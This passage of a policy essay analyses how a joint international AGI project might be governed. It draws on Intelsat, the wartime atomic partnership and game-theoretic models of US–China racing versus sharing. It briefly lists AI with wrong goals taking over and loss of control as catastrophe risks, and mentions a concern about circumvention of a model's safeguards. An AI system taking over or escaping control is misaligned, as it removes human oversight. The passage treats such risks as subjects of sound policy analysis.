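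In the original Intelsat, a member could leave three months after giving notice, though it had to pay its share of contracts already signed. This right gave the United States by far the most bargaining power. If it had left in 1965, it would have taken the manager, the rockets and 61% of the money, so the other members would have had to listen to it even if it had held few votes. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. The leader and its partners would probably argue about withdrawal terms as much as about votes, because those terms would determine who kept the data centers and the model weights.

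### Whether control preserves the lead

Controlling a joint project can let the leader keep its advantage. In Forethought's design, the United States could veto any release of the model weights. It would probably keep most of the work too, since Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. Their staff would learn more from building the models than foreign officials would from overseeing them.

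But the project, not the United States, would own the models. Members would also need the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so American companies that didn't win the contract might have to stop their frontier work. The United States would exchange several leading companies for a controlling share in one project. That could still preserve its lead over outsiders, but only if the project moved as fast as the companies would have.

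Intelsat is weak evidence that a leader's votes protect its technological lead. Europe's first communications satellite, the French and German Symphonie, went up in 1974, 16 years after the first American one, and it needed an American rocket. The American lead lasted even though members could use Intelsat's inventions for free. American control of launches probably contributed more than the voting rules did, and Europe had also started far behind. A leader that wants to keep its AI lead should worry less about its share of the votes than about who learns its training methods.

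Control can also make partners more eager to build an alternative. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat. Europe might have built Eutelsat anyway, to support its own industry.

A veto lets the leader stop the others from sharing something, while a majority lets it go ahead with something they oppose. The American officials of 1968 cared more about keeping the votes to pass decisions than about the veto. In AI the veto may matter more, because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. Under Forethought's rule on founders, the United States would keep its veto, but four allies could stop it from deploying a model. If China deployed a similar model in the meantime, the United States would lose some of the lead it could have kept on its own.

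### Whether a strong leader should accept limits early

The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state can gain by restraining itself. The winner of a major war has more power than it can expect to keep, and weaker states will resist if it dominates them and wait for it to decline. They have less to fear and more reason to cooperate if it commits itself to institutions that limit its power over them. Institutions are hard to dismantle, so they may go on serving the leader's interests after it has weakened. His main example is the order the United States built with its allies after 1945.

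An invented example shows how likely a leader must think it is to be overtaken before joining is the better choice. Suppose that dominating others is worth 10 to the leader this decade. Next decade, its position will be worth another 10 if it is still ahead, but only 2 if it has been overtaken. A shared institution would be worth 7 in each decade, or 14 in total. If p is the chance of being overtaken, the expected value of dominance is 10 + 10(1 − p) + 2p = 20 − 8p, so the institution is better only if p is above 75%. A leader that cares less about the next decade than about this one would need to be even surer that it will be overtaken.

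Intelsat fits this argument only in part. The United States brought in partners while it was strong enough to build the system alone, and it gave them some power to block its decisions, but it postponed serious limits on its own power. Forethought explains that Washington cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. The leader in Ikenberry's argument does nearly the opposite, giving up some power early to protect its position later.

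The *INTELSAT Conference Issues* papers don't support Ikenberry much either. Officials gave up the veto because they thought they couldn't keep it, and they wanted something in return. They advised against asking for weighted votes at the conference itself, because partners would resent it and others would present it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. But they treated restraint mostly as a concession needed to reach agreement, and hardly at all as a way to benefit later.

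Intelsat did fairly well as an investment. It held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and the Soviet Union's competing system stayed small. The United States then helped end the arrangement when President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then the Cold War was over, and Washington had less need of the influence Intelsat had given it.

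Forethought's draft treaty postpones the permanent arrangements in the same way. They would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States would have had the most influence in choosing the developer, setting the AI's values and deciding when to use it. The promise of new terms was worth something to Intelsat's members because new satellites would replace the early ones, but a promise to renegotiate after AGI might be worth very little if AGI gave the United States a lasting advantage.

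It's also doubtful that American officials expect their country to decline. The American share of the world's AI compute is still growing, and a leader that expects to grow stronger has little need for Ikenberry's insurance. Officials who judge the lead by models instead of chips might feel less secure, since Chinese developers are only months behind. They might see a reason to settle the rules early, but they could just as easily conclude that they don't have time to work with partners.

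### Whether a controlled project is still joint

Forethought requires the governments in an international project to oversee it "meaningfully". One test is whether the other members could stop the leader from doing something it wanted to do.

By that test, Belfield's project, with several sponsors but only one overseer, would be joint only to the extent that allies could hurt the United States by leaving. The project in Forethought's summary would clearly be joint, because four allies could block a major decision. The draft treaty's project might not be, depending on who bought the remaining equity.

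Europe could at least delay Intelsat's most important decisions, so the project was joint from the start, though only barely. Its committee made most decisions unanimously. It's unclear from the voting record whether the United States compromised to keep its partners happy or its partners saw no point in voting against a member with 61% of the votes.

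## Why junior members might accept a subordinate role

A junior member, like the leader, joins only if membership is worth more to it than staying out. For Britain, Japan or Germany, staying out is a fairly poor option, and the United States can make it worse. Nobody has offered them an equal partnership, so their governments might accept terms they consider unfair rather than be excluded.

### Four choices

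A mid-sized country can take a minor share in an American-led project, buy access to American models, join a project without the United States, or do without the most advanced AI.

Most countries now buy access to frontier AI, which costs little at first. The risk of relying on that access became obvious on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced model, Mythos 5, and a more limited public version, Fable 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen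 partner countries would get Mythos, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

Washington later lifted the order, which doesn't seem to have been meant to pressure allies. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and American customers lost access too. But every foreign government learned that Washington could cut off its access in an afternoon.

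A country that does without the best models can still use open-weight ones, which are a few months behind. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The larger this premium is, the more a country loses when someone cuts off its access to the best systems.

In an invented example, uninterrupted access to the best models is worth 10 to a country, a minor share in a joint project is worth 7, and open-weight models, which the country would use if its access were cut off, are worth 6. If p is the chance of a cutoff, buying access is worth 10 − 4p, so the country should join only if p is above 75%. If the frontier premium grows until open-weight models are worth 2, buying access is worth 10 − 8p, and the country should join if p is above 37.5%.

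The example assumes that the project itself can't cut the country off. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Without a guarantee it can rely on, the state would give up its alternatives and could still be cut off, as buyers can be now.

### When the leader can take away the past

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that "go-it-alone power" explains why governments sometimes join arrangements that leave them worse off than before. Some states can go ahead without the others, and doing so ends the situation the others preferred. The others must then choose between joining and being left out.

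One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico's leaders had preferred not to have a free trade agreement with the United States. Then Canada signed one in 1988, and its better access to the American market threatened to draw trade and investment away from Mexico. Mexico then asked for an agreement too.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose today's open market in AI is worth 8 to Germany, a minor share in an American project is worth 5, and exclusion is worth 2. If the United States closes the market, Germany will join the project and end up 3 worse off than before. Anyone who saw Germany sign without being threatened might wrongly conclude that both sides had gained.

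Even if the leader didn't want this result, it could close the market for fear that terrorists or Chinese spies would get its models, and Germany would face the same choice. Forethought similarly argues that other countries would join its proposed project because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would have comparatively little control over it or share in its benefits, and at worst could lose all their power. That gives them a strong reason to join, but it doesn't guarantee them good terms.

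Gruber's argument works only if exclusion is worse for junior members than membership. The United States can withdraw American models, but excluded countries could still use Chinese models whose weights are already public. As long as those models stay close to the frontier, the United States has less go-it-alone power in AI than one would expect from its share of the world's compute.

### Voice opportunities

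In a 1995 article on Europe's monetary union, Joseph Grieco argued that weaker but still influential states seek rules that give them "voice opportunities", effective chances to express their interests and limit a stronger partner's domination. In the 1980s, Germany's central bank set interest rates to suit Germany, and France and Italy largely had to follow to keep their currencies in line. In a European central bank, each country's governor would have a vote.

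Gruber mainly explains why a weak state would join at all, and Grieco what it would ask for. Grieco's idea helps less in explaining why the stronger state would agree. Many historians think Germany gave up its central bank's dominance partly because it wanted French support for reunification, so France had something to trade.

Mid-sized states would have to trade something for a say in an AI project too. If they have nothing the United States needs, they may have to accept a project like the one Belfield expects, in which allies are consulted but have no vote.

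### Europe's choice over Intelsat

Europe's decision to join Intelsat supports both explanations. European governments owned cable and radio networks, many linking colonies and former colonies, and had good reason to prefer them to satellites. According to Forethought, the US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever either would work. A transatlantic cable needs a partner at each end, so Europe couldn't preserve the old system alone.

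European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system but realised that their technology wasn't good enough, so they decided to get the best deal they could from the United States. They met three times in 1963 to work out a common position and then negotiated as a bloc, which gave them more bargaining power. This also suited the Americans, who expected a single negotiation to be faster than many.

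The Europeans accepted a minority of the votes but got access to the technology and a promise of new terms later. Washington made that promise largely to satisfy them, and the promise brought Europe more influence in the permanent agreement.

Europe had some leverage even without satellites of its own. The American system needed ground stations abroad and radio frequencies assigned by an international body in which each country had one vote. In AI, the United States depends on allies' chipmaking machines and factories, which are harder to replace.

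### What allies could threaten

Forethought lists threats that allies could make if the United States tried to build AGI without them. The more extreme threats would be plausible mainly if governments expected an intelligence explosion.

| Threat | Who could make it | Why Washington might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, with Japanese and German suppliers | Existing factories would keep running for a while, and Washington could retaliate |
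| Withhold chips or memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Both rely on the United States for defense |
| Supply China instead | Any of these states | They would be strengthening a state that several of them fear |
| Close markets to American AI | The European Union, Japan and others | Their own companies would lose useful tools |
| Build a rival AI project | A coalition of mid-sized states | It would be slow and would need American-designed chips |
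| Carry out cyberattacks or military strikes | A few well-armed states | It would end the alliance and might start a war |

Taiwan best illustrates why a junior member might accept a subordinate role. It could hurt American AI companies faster than any other ally could, but it also depends more than most on American protection. Before using that leverage, the Taiwanese government would have to believe that losing influence over AI was worse than facing China with less American help.

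Belfield is also skeptical of an allied project without the United States. Such a project could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But if Washington withdrew its military protection in response, Japan and South Korea would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons. Belfield finds both options doubtful and calls the project "very much a second-best alternative" to joining an American one.

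The Netherlands has no hostile neighbor, but the United States could retaliate in other ways. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American rules already cover some foreign chipmaking equipment made with American technology. Brookings expects that even a cautious coalition of mid-sized states could face new conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through defense ties. It advises such states to present their place in the supply chain as a reason for all sides to show restraint, rather than use it as a weapon.

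Closing markets is probably the most believable serious threat. European regulators already impose conditions on American technology companies, and Brookings notes that some have changed their behavior to keep access to Europe. Europe could tighten the conditions gradually, without immediately risking its defense or its supply of chips. But European companies would also be hurt, and the threat would have little effect on an American government that cared more about AI's military value than about sales.

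A threat from allies may work even if Washington thinks it is probably empty. Suppose the United States would lose 2 units of value by giving allies a veto over a few decisions, and 40 if they halted chip supplies. Washington should then concede if it sees more than a 5% chance that the allies would carry out the threat. Forethought similarly argues that allies might not need very credible threats to persuade the United States, because it would still control most of what happened. However, allies also gain less from smaller concessions.

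Allies would have more leverage before the project starts than after. Forethought notes that American dependence on suppliers could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. If the allies negotiate separately, Washington can also offer one of them a good deal and leave the others weaker. Forethought therefore recommends that a small group of democracies agree among themselves before approaching the United States.

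### A project without the United States

The most detailed case for going ahead without either superpower is the *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Abecassis and 28 colleagues published in November 2025. The *Blueprint* argues that "AI bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone, could together build competitive models. It also considers such a partnership essential to their sovereignty and security, because they risk exploitation if they rely on American or Chinese AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily if they limit their use of it.

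The economic argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the case, compares training to writing a book and running to printing copies. Training, like writing, costs the same however many people use the result, so countries save money by sharing that cost. Each country can then pay to run its own copies and keep control of sensitive uses.

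Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Ten countries could buy that cluster for about $2 billion each. But a developer needs many experiments and several large runs to stay at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge that other estimates are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while the paper's projection for that year was $1.1 billion.

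The writer Anton Leicht has estimated that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models, as Reed reports. Rich countries could afford $125 billion a year between them if they agreed it was urgent. But Leicht has warned against building models "at all costs" and recommends a mix of less advanced domestic models and import deals with several suppliers, so that no single cutoff would leave a country without AI.

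The other G7 countries are far behind the United States in compute. An October 2025 list of known AI clusters put their combined total at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues hoped to narrow the gap with five European "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Google alone already has far more, though the newer chips in the gigafactories might each be as powerful as several H100s.

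Their figure for talent looks much better, with 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so the project would have to persuade many of them to leave. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries, large computers and a responsible mission could persuade them. Their list is based on Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning", so it may miss some of the people who build today's best models.

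Chips are the most serious problem for independence. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that every strategy in practice requires American-made chips. A project meant to protect its members from an American cutoff of models could therefore still lose its supply of American chips. It would be safer in one respect, because a country that owns its chips can keep using them after sales stop, while a customer of Anthropic can lose access the same day.

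Other critics think the money would do more good elsewhere. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries such as Britain and Canada can't win a race to build ever larger models, and that using AI widely often matters as much as having a slightly better model. Brookings would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other settings where buyers care who controls the system. It also points out that nearly free Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

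Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might see an independent set of AI systems as a security challenge and use bilateral deals to stop it. There is some sign of this in a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. According to Brookings, the draft tells governments that they can't combine the Pax Silica supply-chain pact with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. It seems aimed mainly at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

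### What mid-sized states have done since

No group of governments has started the project that Abecassis and colleagues proposed. Canada and Germany have probably taken the clearest diplomatic step towards such a project. In February 2026 their ministers signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for cooperation among trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha made a deal. Goldman presented it as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology (*Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, 2026).

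Most of the other efforts are national. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the British company Cosine has recruited BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Japan's Noetra is developing models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organizations, according to Brookings. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too will depend on American suppliers. South Korea supports several competing groups of developers. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

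Europe is behind the schedule that Abecassis and colleagues relied on. The European Commission didn't invite bids for the gigafactories until July 30, 2026, so five working sites by 2027 now look very unlikely. The plan is for up to seven sites, funded by up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings thinks that a serious effort in industrial AI alone would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

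Governments have also been careful not to offend Washington. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security but said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June, days after the order to Anthropic, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Gruber would have expected this response, since Washington had just shown how easily it could end the open market.

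### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain and Canada accepted a junior role in the American atomic bomb project, and the United States ended the cooperation after the war.

Britain had been ahead at first. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to begin a serious effort. That October, President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. The British answered slowly and coolly, partly because they doubted American security and wanted to keep control of their own project. They responded much as people expect the United States to respond to a joint AI project, but they still lost their lead to the Americans within a year.

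In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic bomb project, warned Winston Churchill that the country's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and urged him to agree to a merger with the American project while Britain still had something to offer. By early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing most of their information. Britain considered building a bomb alone but could hardly afford the factories during the war.

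Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Each country would need the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country or tell outsiders about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists would share their research fully, but sharing information about large plants would require special arrangements. The American president would decide what share of any postwar commercial benefits Britain deserved.

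British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, while Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. Belfield says the two allies mainly contributed research and some scientists to an American project and had no part in its decisions. Britain did have a formal right to refuse consent to the bomb's use, but it consented in July 1945, after the Americans had decided to use the bomb against Japan.

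Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, and President Truman signed a similar statement in November 1945. But in August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic weapons information with any other country. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, so most members of Congress voted without knowing it existed. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreement.

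Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb, tested one in October 1952, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The next year Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, which at the time meant only Britain. The two countries signed a new agreement that July. The Soviet launch of Sputnik the previous autumn had also made Washington keener to work with allies, so Britain's weapons may not have been enough by themselves to secure the agreement. Canada had kept a civilian nuclear program but had built no weapons, and it got no comparable access.

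#### What would have protected them

A public agreement approved by Congress would have helped, because legislators would have known what they were breaking. It would not have bound them completely, since Congress can override a treaty with a later law. A president's promise alone would be an even weaker basis for an AI project.

The timing of the exchange also mattered. British scientists did their work during the war, but Britain expected to get most of its reward afterwards, when the United States no longer needed their help. Uranium was different because the Americans wanted more of it every year. In 1948 Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use and let the United States have a larger share of the available ore in return for some technical information. This was a poor bargain, but without the uranium Britain might have got nothing.

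Chips are like the uranium in this respect, while a single payment towards a training run is like the scientists' wartime work. A supplier in a joint AI project could protect itself by releasing each year's chips or machines only after receiving that year's models. Countries that could offer only money or research might contribute in stages, although the leader could refuse if it had enough of both.

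Britain was also able to rebuild what it had lost. Its scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about the bomb, but much less about the American plants that made its explosive material. To keep the same option, junior members of an AI project would want their own people in every part of the work and enough compute at home to use what they learned. Votes, kill switches and split model weights could delay a cutoff but would not help a country build a replacement.

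Forethought's ban on frontier training outside the project would make this kind of recovery difficult. If the United States later expelled a junior member, the expelled country would have spent years without a program like the one that brought Britain back into the partnership in 1958.

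## When sharing with a rival beats racing it

Allies may accept a minor role in an American-led project because their alternatives are poor. China is less likely to accept one because its models are only months behind, and it would probably want a nearly equal share. The United States would then have to choose between sharing its most advanced AI with its main rival and trying to beat it.

The choice depends on how likely the United States is to win a race, how much winning is worth, and how likely the race is to end in disaster for both countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) combines these three quantities in one inequality. Aarne and Petrie use it mainly to analyze whether two powers would keep to a treaty limiting AI, but they also apply it to the decision to sign.

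### The basic calculation

Suppose sharing is worth 1 to the leader. Winning a race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe, is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as a major war or an AI system that nobody can control. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the leader wins with probability q.

Racing is therefore worth W(1 − p)q, and the leader should share if:

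W(1 − p)q < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, W is 1.5 and p is 0.1. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × q = 1.35q, which is less than the value of sharing, 1, only if q is below 0.74. A leader with a 60% chance of winning would get 0.81 from racing and should share, while one with an 80% chance would get 1.08 and should race.

The leader with the 80% chance might still prefer sharing if it thought the race was more dangerous. Racing is worth 1.2(1 − p) to it, which is less than 1 when p is above one sixth.

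The rival could also offer a concession, such as extra votes or a larger share of the compute, which would have to be worth at least 0.08 to the leader. The rival has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth 1.35 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, and it would gain 0.73 by sharing instead. If both states value things in roughly the same way, the concession would take up only a small part of that gain.

Even a leader that is certain to win (q = 1) should share if the risk is high enough. Racing is worth W(1 − p), which is less than the 1 it would get from sharing if p is above 1 − 1/W. At W = 1.5, the threshold is one third. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from their inequality. Under their version, at W = 4 the leader should share at any risk above 25%, but racing at that risk would be worth 4 × 0.75 = 3. The correct threshold is 75%, which is higher than at W = 1.5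 because a bigger prize justifies taking more risk.

The table gives the chance of winning below which the leader should share:

| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Always share | Always share |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Always share |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 29% | 40% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 14% | 20% |

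The result depends heavily on W, which is the hardest number to estimate. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They think W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 for a state that mostly wanted to keep what it had. At W = 10 and a 10% risk, a state should race even if it has only a one-in-eight chance of winning.

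The evidence for the 10% risk is slightly better. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the survey allowed for possible cooperation between countries, and because respondents probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers. Both reasons are sensible, but doubling the figure is still a guess.

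### More realistic assumptions

Most governments would consider losing to a rival bad, but better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede this and accept that it could make racing more tempting. If losing is worth L, racing is worth (1 − p)(Wq + L(1 − q)). With L = 0.3, a leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 1.13 from racing instead of 1.08, and should share only if p is above 21%. The value of racing rises much more for the rival, from 0.27 to 0.49, so the rival has less reason to offer concessions.

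A joint project could also end in catastrophe. If the probability of that is s, sharing is worth 1 − s. With s = 5%, the same leader would share only if p was above 21% when losing is again worth 0, or above 25% when losing is worth 0.3. If the leader thought the project was as dangerous as the race, the risk would cancel out, and it would share only if Wq was below 1.

How much safer the project would be depends on the kind of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five:

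- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- The people who control AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid changes disrupt one part of society after another until it breaks down.
- People gradually hand over power to AI because those who don't can't compete.

A joint US–China project would remove much of the reason for a preventive war between the two countries. It could reduce the risk of an AI takeover if its members used the time they gained to test their systems, but not if they kept building them as fast as before. It might make the two countries more likely to dominate others, since no outside power could resist them together.

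A race might also have no decisive winner. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and that both states would then stay roughly where they are, which is worth 1 to each. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning a decisive race, racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.99, so sharing is slightly better. But the value of racing to the rival rises from 0.27 to 0.585, because the rival is less likely to end up at the leader's mercy.

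### From a treaty to a joint project

Aarne and Petrie had in mind a treaty under which security hardware attached to AI chips would let each state check that the other was obeying the limits, or would enforce them directly. Each state would keep its own models and methods, so sharing would preserve the present balance of power without the dangers of a race.

A joint project with China would change that balance, because China would get the leader's newest models and learn how to build them. The leader might therefore value the project at less than 1, especially if it subtracted something for its partner's gains, as in Grieco's formula. But it might value the project at more than 1 if pooling chips and researchers produced new medicines or cheaper energy sooner.

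Good arguments against racing are also not enough to justify a joint project, because the leader has other options. It could keep developing AI without an all-out race, or sign a treaty that limits AI without pooling anything. If a treaty is worth 1 to the leader, a joint project 0.9 and racing 0.8, the leader should choose the treaty, even though a joint project beats racing.

A joint project may have the advantage of needing less inspection. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that giving one international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI would require less invasive monitoring than checking what every state was building, though it might reduce national sovereignty. The body might not need to threaten outsiders, because they could see that it was too far ahead to catch. But powerful states tend to be wary of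 such bodies because a rival might gain control of them. These benefits also depend on both sides keeping the bargain, which is a separate problem.

### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race generally expect both W and q to be high. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in an influential 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage and disputes it.

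The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president, is about as optimistic. It concludes that with decisive action the United States "can secure dominance for the next century". It recommends running several programs modelled on the Manhattan Project in parallel and building a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. It also recommends that the National Security Council prepare ways to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others turn against the United States.

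The memo's own comparison leaves q less certain. The United States had better models and, in 2023, almost nine times as much private AI investment as China. But China generated about twice as much electricity in 2022 and had at least two national programs aimed at AGI, while the United States had none. The memo warns that weak and fragmented efforts would let China take the lead over time.

On this view, Washington can raise q by spending more. In Aarne and Petrie's example, raising q from 70% to 80% increases the value of racing from 0.945 to 1.08, which gives a leader that should have shared a reason to race. But if the extra haste also raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, racing is worth only 0.96. The memo covers this risk very briefly, although it discusses how to win at length.

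Some supporters of racing accept that the risk is serious but doubt that going slower would reduce it much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, describe two arguments for it. The first is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. The second is that advanced AI could do much of the safety research itself. If progress on safety depends on progress in AI, a slower project would have more time for safety research but less advanced systems to study and use.

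Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. They also point out that many safety methods are tests for danger, which are little use if nobody will stop when a model fails. This reply seems stronger, because a slower project would eventually get the same tools and have more time to use them.

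The case for racing is stronger if China can't be trusted to hold back. In the basic calculation, fear of losing is a reason to share, because a state that races might lose. But if China would race anyway, the United States could also lose by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, even though this creates a 10% risk to humanity. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would change the decision.

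### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts a premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this would make racing extremely dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman start with the risk of war. An AI system that could defeat any army would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. They think the United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself.

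None of these conditions helps the case for racing much. If China didn't understand the technology, there would be no race. The project would probably be too large to hide, and if China had a good chance of winning, America's chance of winning, q, would not be very high. So the risk of catastrophe, p, may rise with q, because a rival that is sure to lose has the most reason to attack. If a leader with an 80% chance of winning faces a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, racing is worth 0.9 to it, and it should share.

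The next danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very rapidly, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement would leave developers little time to find new ways of controlling each system.

Even a successful American project could give a few officials or executives enough power to take over the country, which makes winning worth less to citizens who value democracy.

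Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If t is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10t and that of racing is 2t + (1 − t), so a state should hold back if t is above one ninth. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because they assigned a value of 10 to both states holding back, a number they chose to illustrate the argument.

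Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion step by step. They begin with the situation as supporters of racing see it, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then change one number at a time:

| | Both hold back | A state races alone | Both race | A state holds back alone | When a state should hold back |
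|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| With more risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| With less chance of a decisive victory | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | At best a tie, if it is certain the other will |
| With larger benefits from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the other is more than 33% likely to |

The last column follows from their numbers, which they intend only to rank the outcomes. It shows that their argument about catastrophic risk does not by itself change a state's decision, because they count the extra risk only when both states race. But a single careless state could build an AI system that took over. If racing were also more dangerous when only one state did it, the case against racing would be stronger than their table suggests.

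Their doubts about victory are more important. They think that a slightly better AI system may not be enough to dominate a rival, and that the leader might need to be many generations ahead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories can't build as fast as programmers can improve software. Meanwhile, rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers. Fearon's argument that nuclear retaliation would still deter an attack also supports these doubts.

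These doubts weaken part of *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence wouldn't give the United States a decisive advantage, China would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. The argument that the race is very dangerous because winning is worth a great deal therefore conflicts with the argument that winning is worth less than people suppose, unless governments wrongly believe the advantage would be decisive and act on that belief.

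The benefits of cooperation in the last row also need more support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because states could reduce the risks further by working together and deterring each other. They list many ways to do this, including joint safety research and shared testing rules, but don't estimate how much these would help. Nearly all of them would limit or coordinate national projects, so the list supports a treaty more than a joint frontier project.

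### Technology in return for restraint

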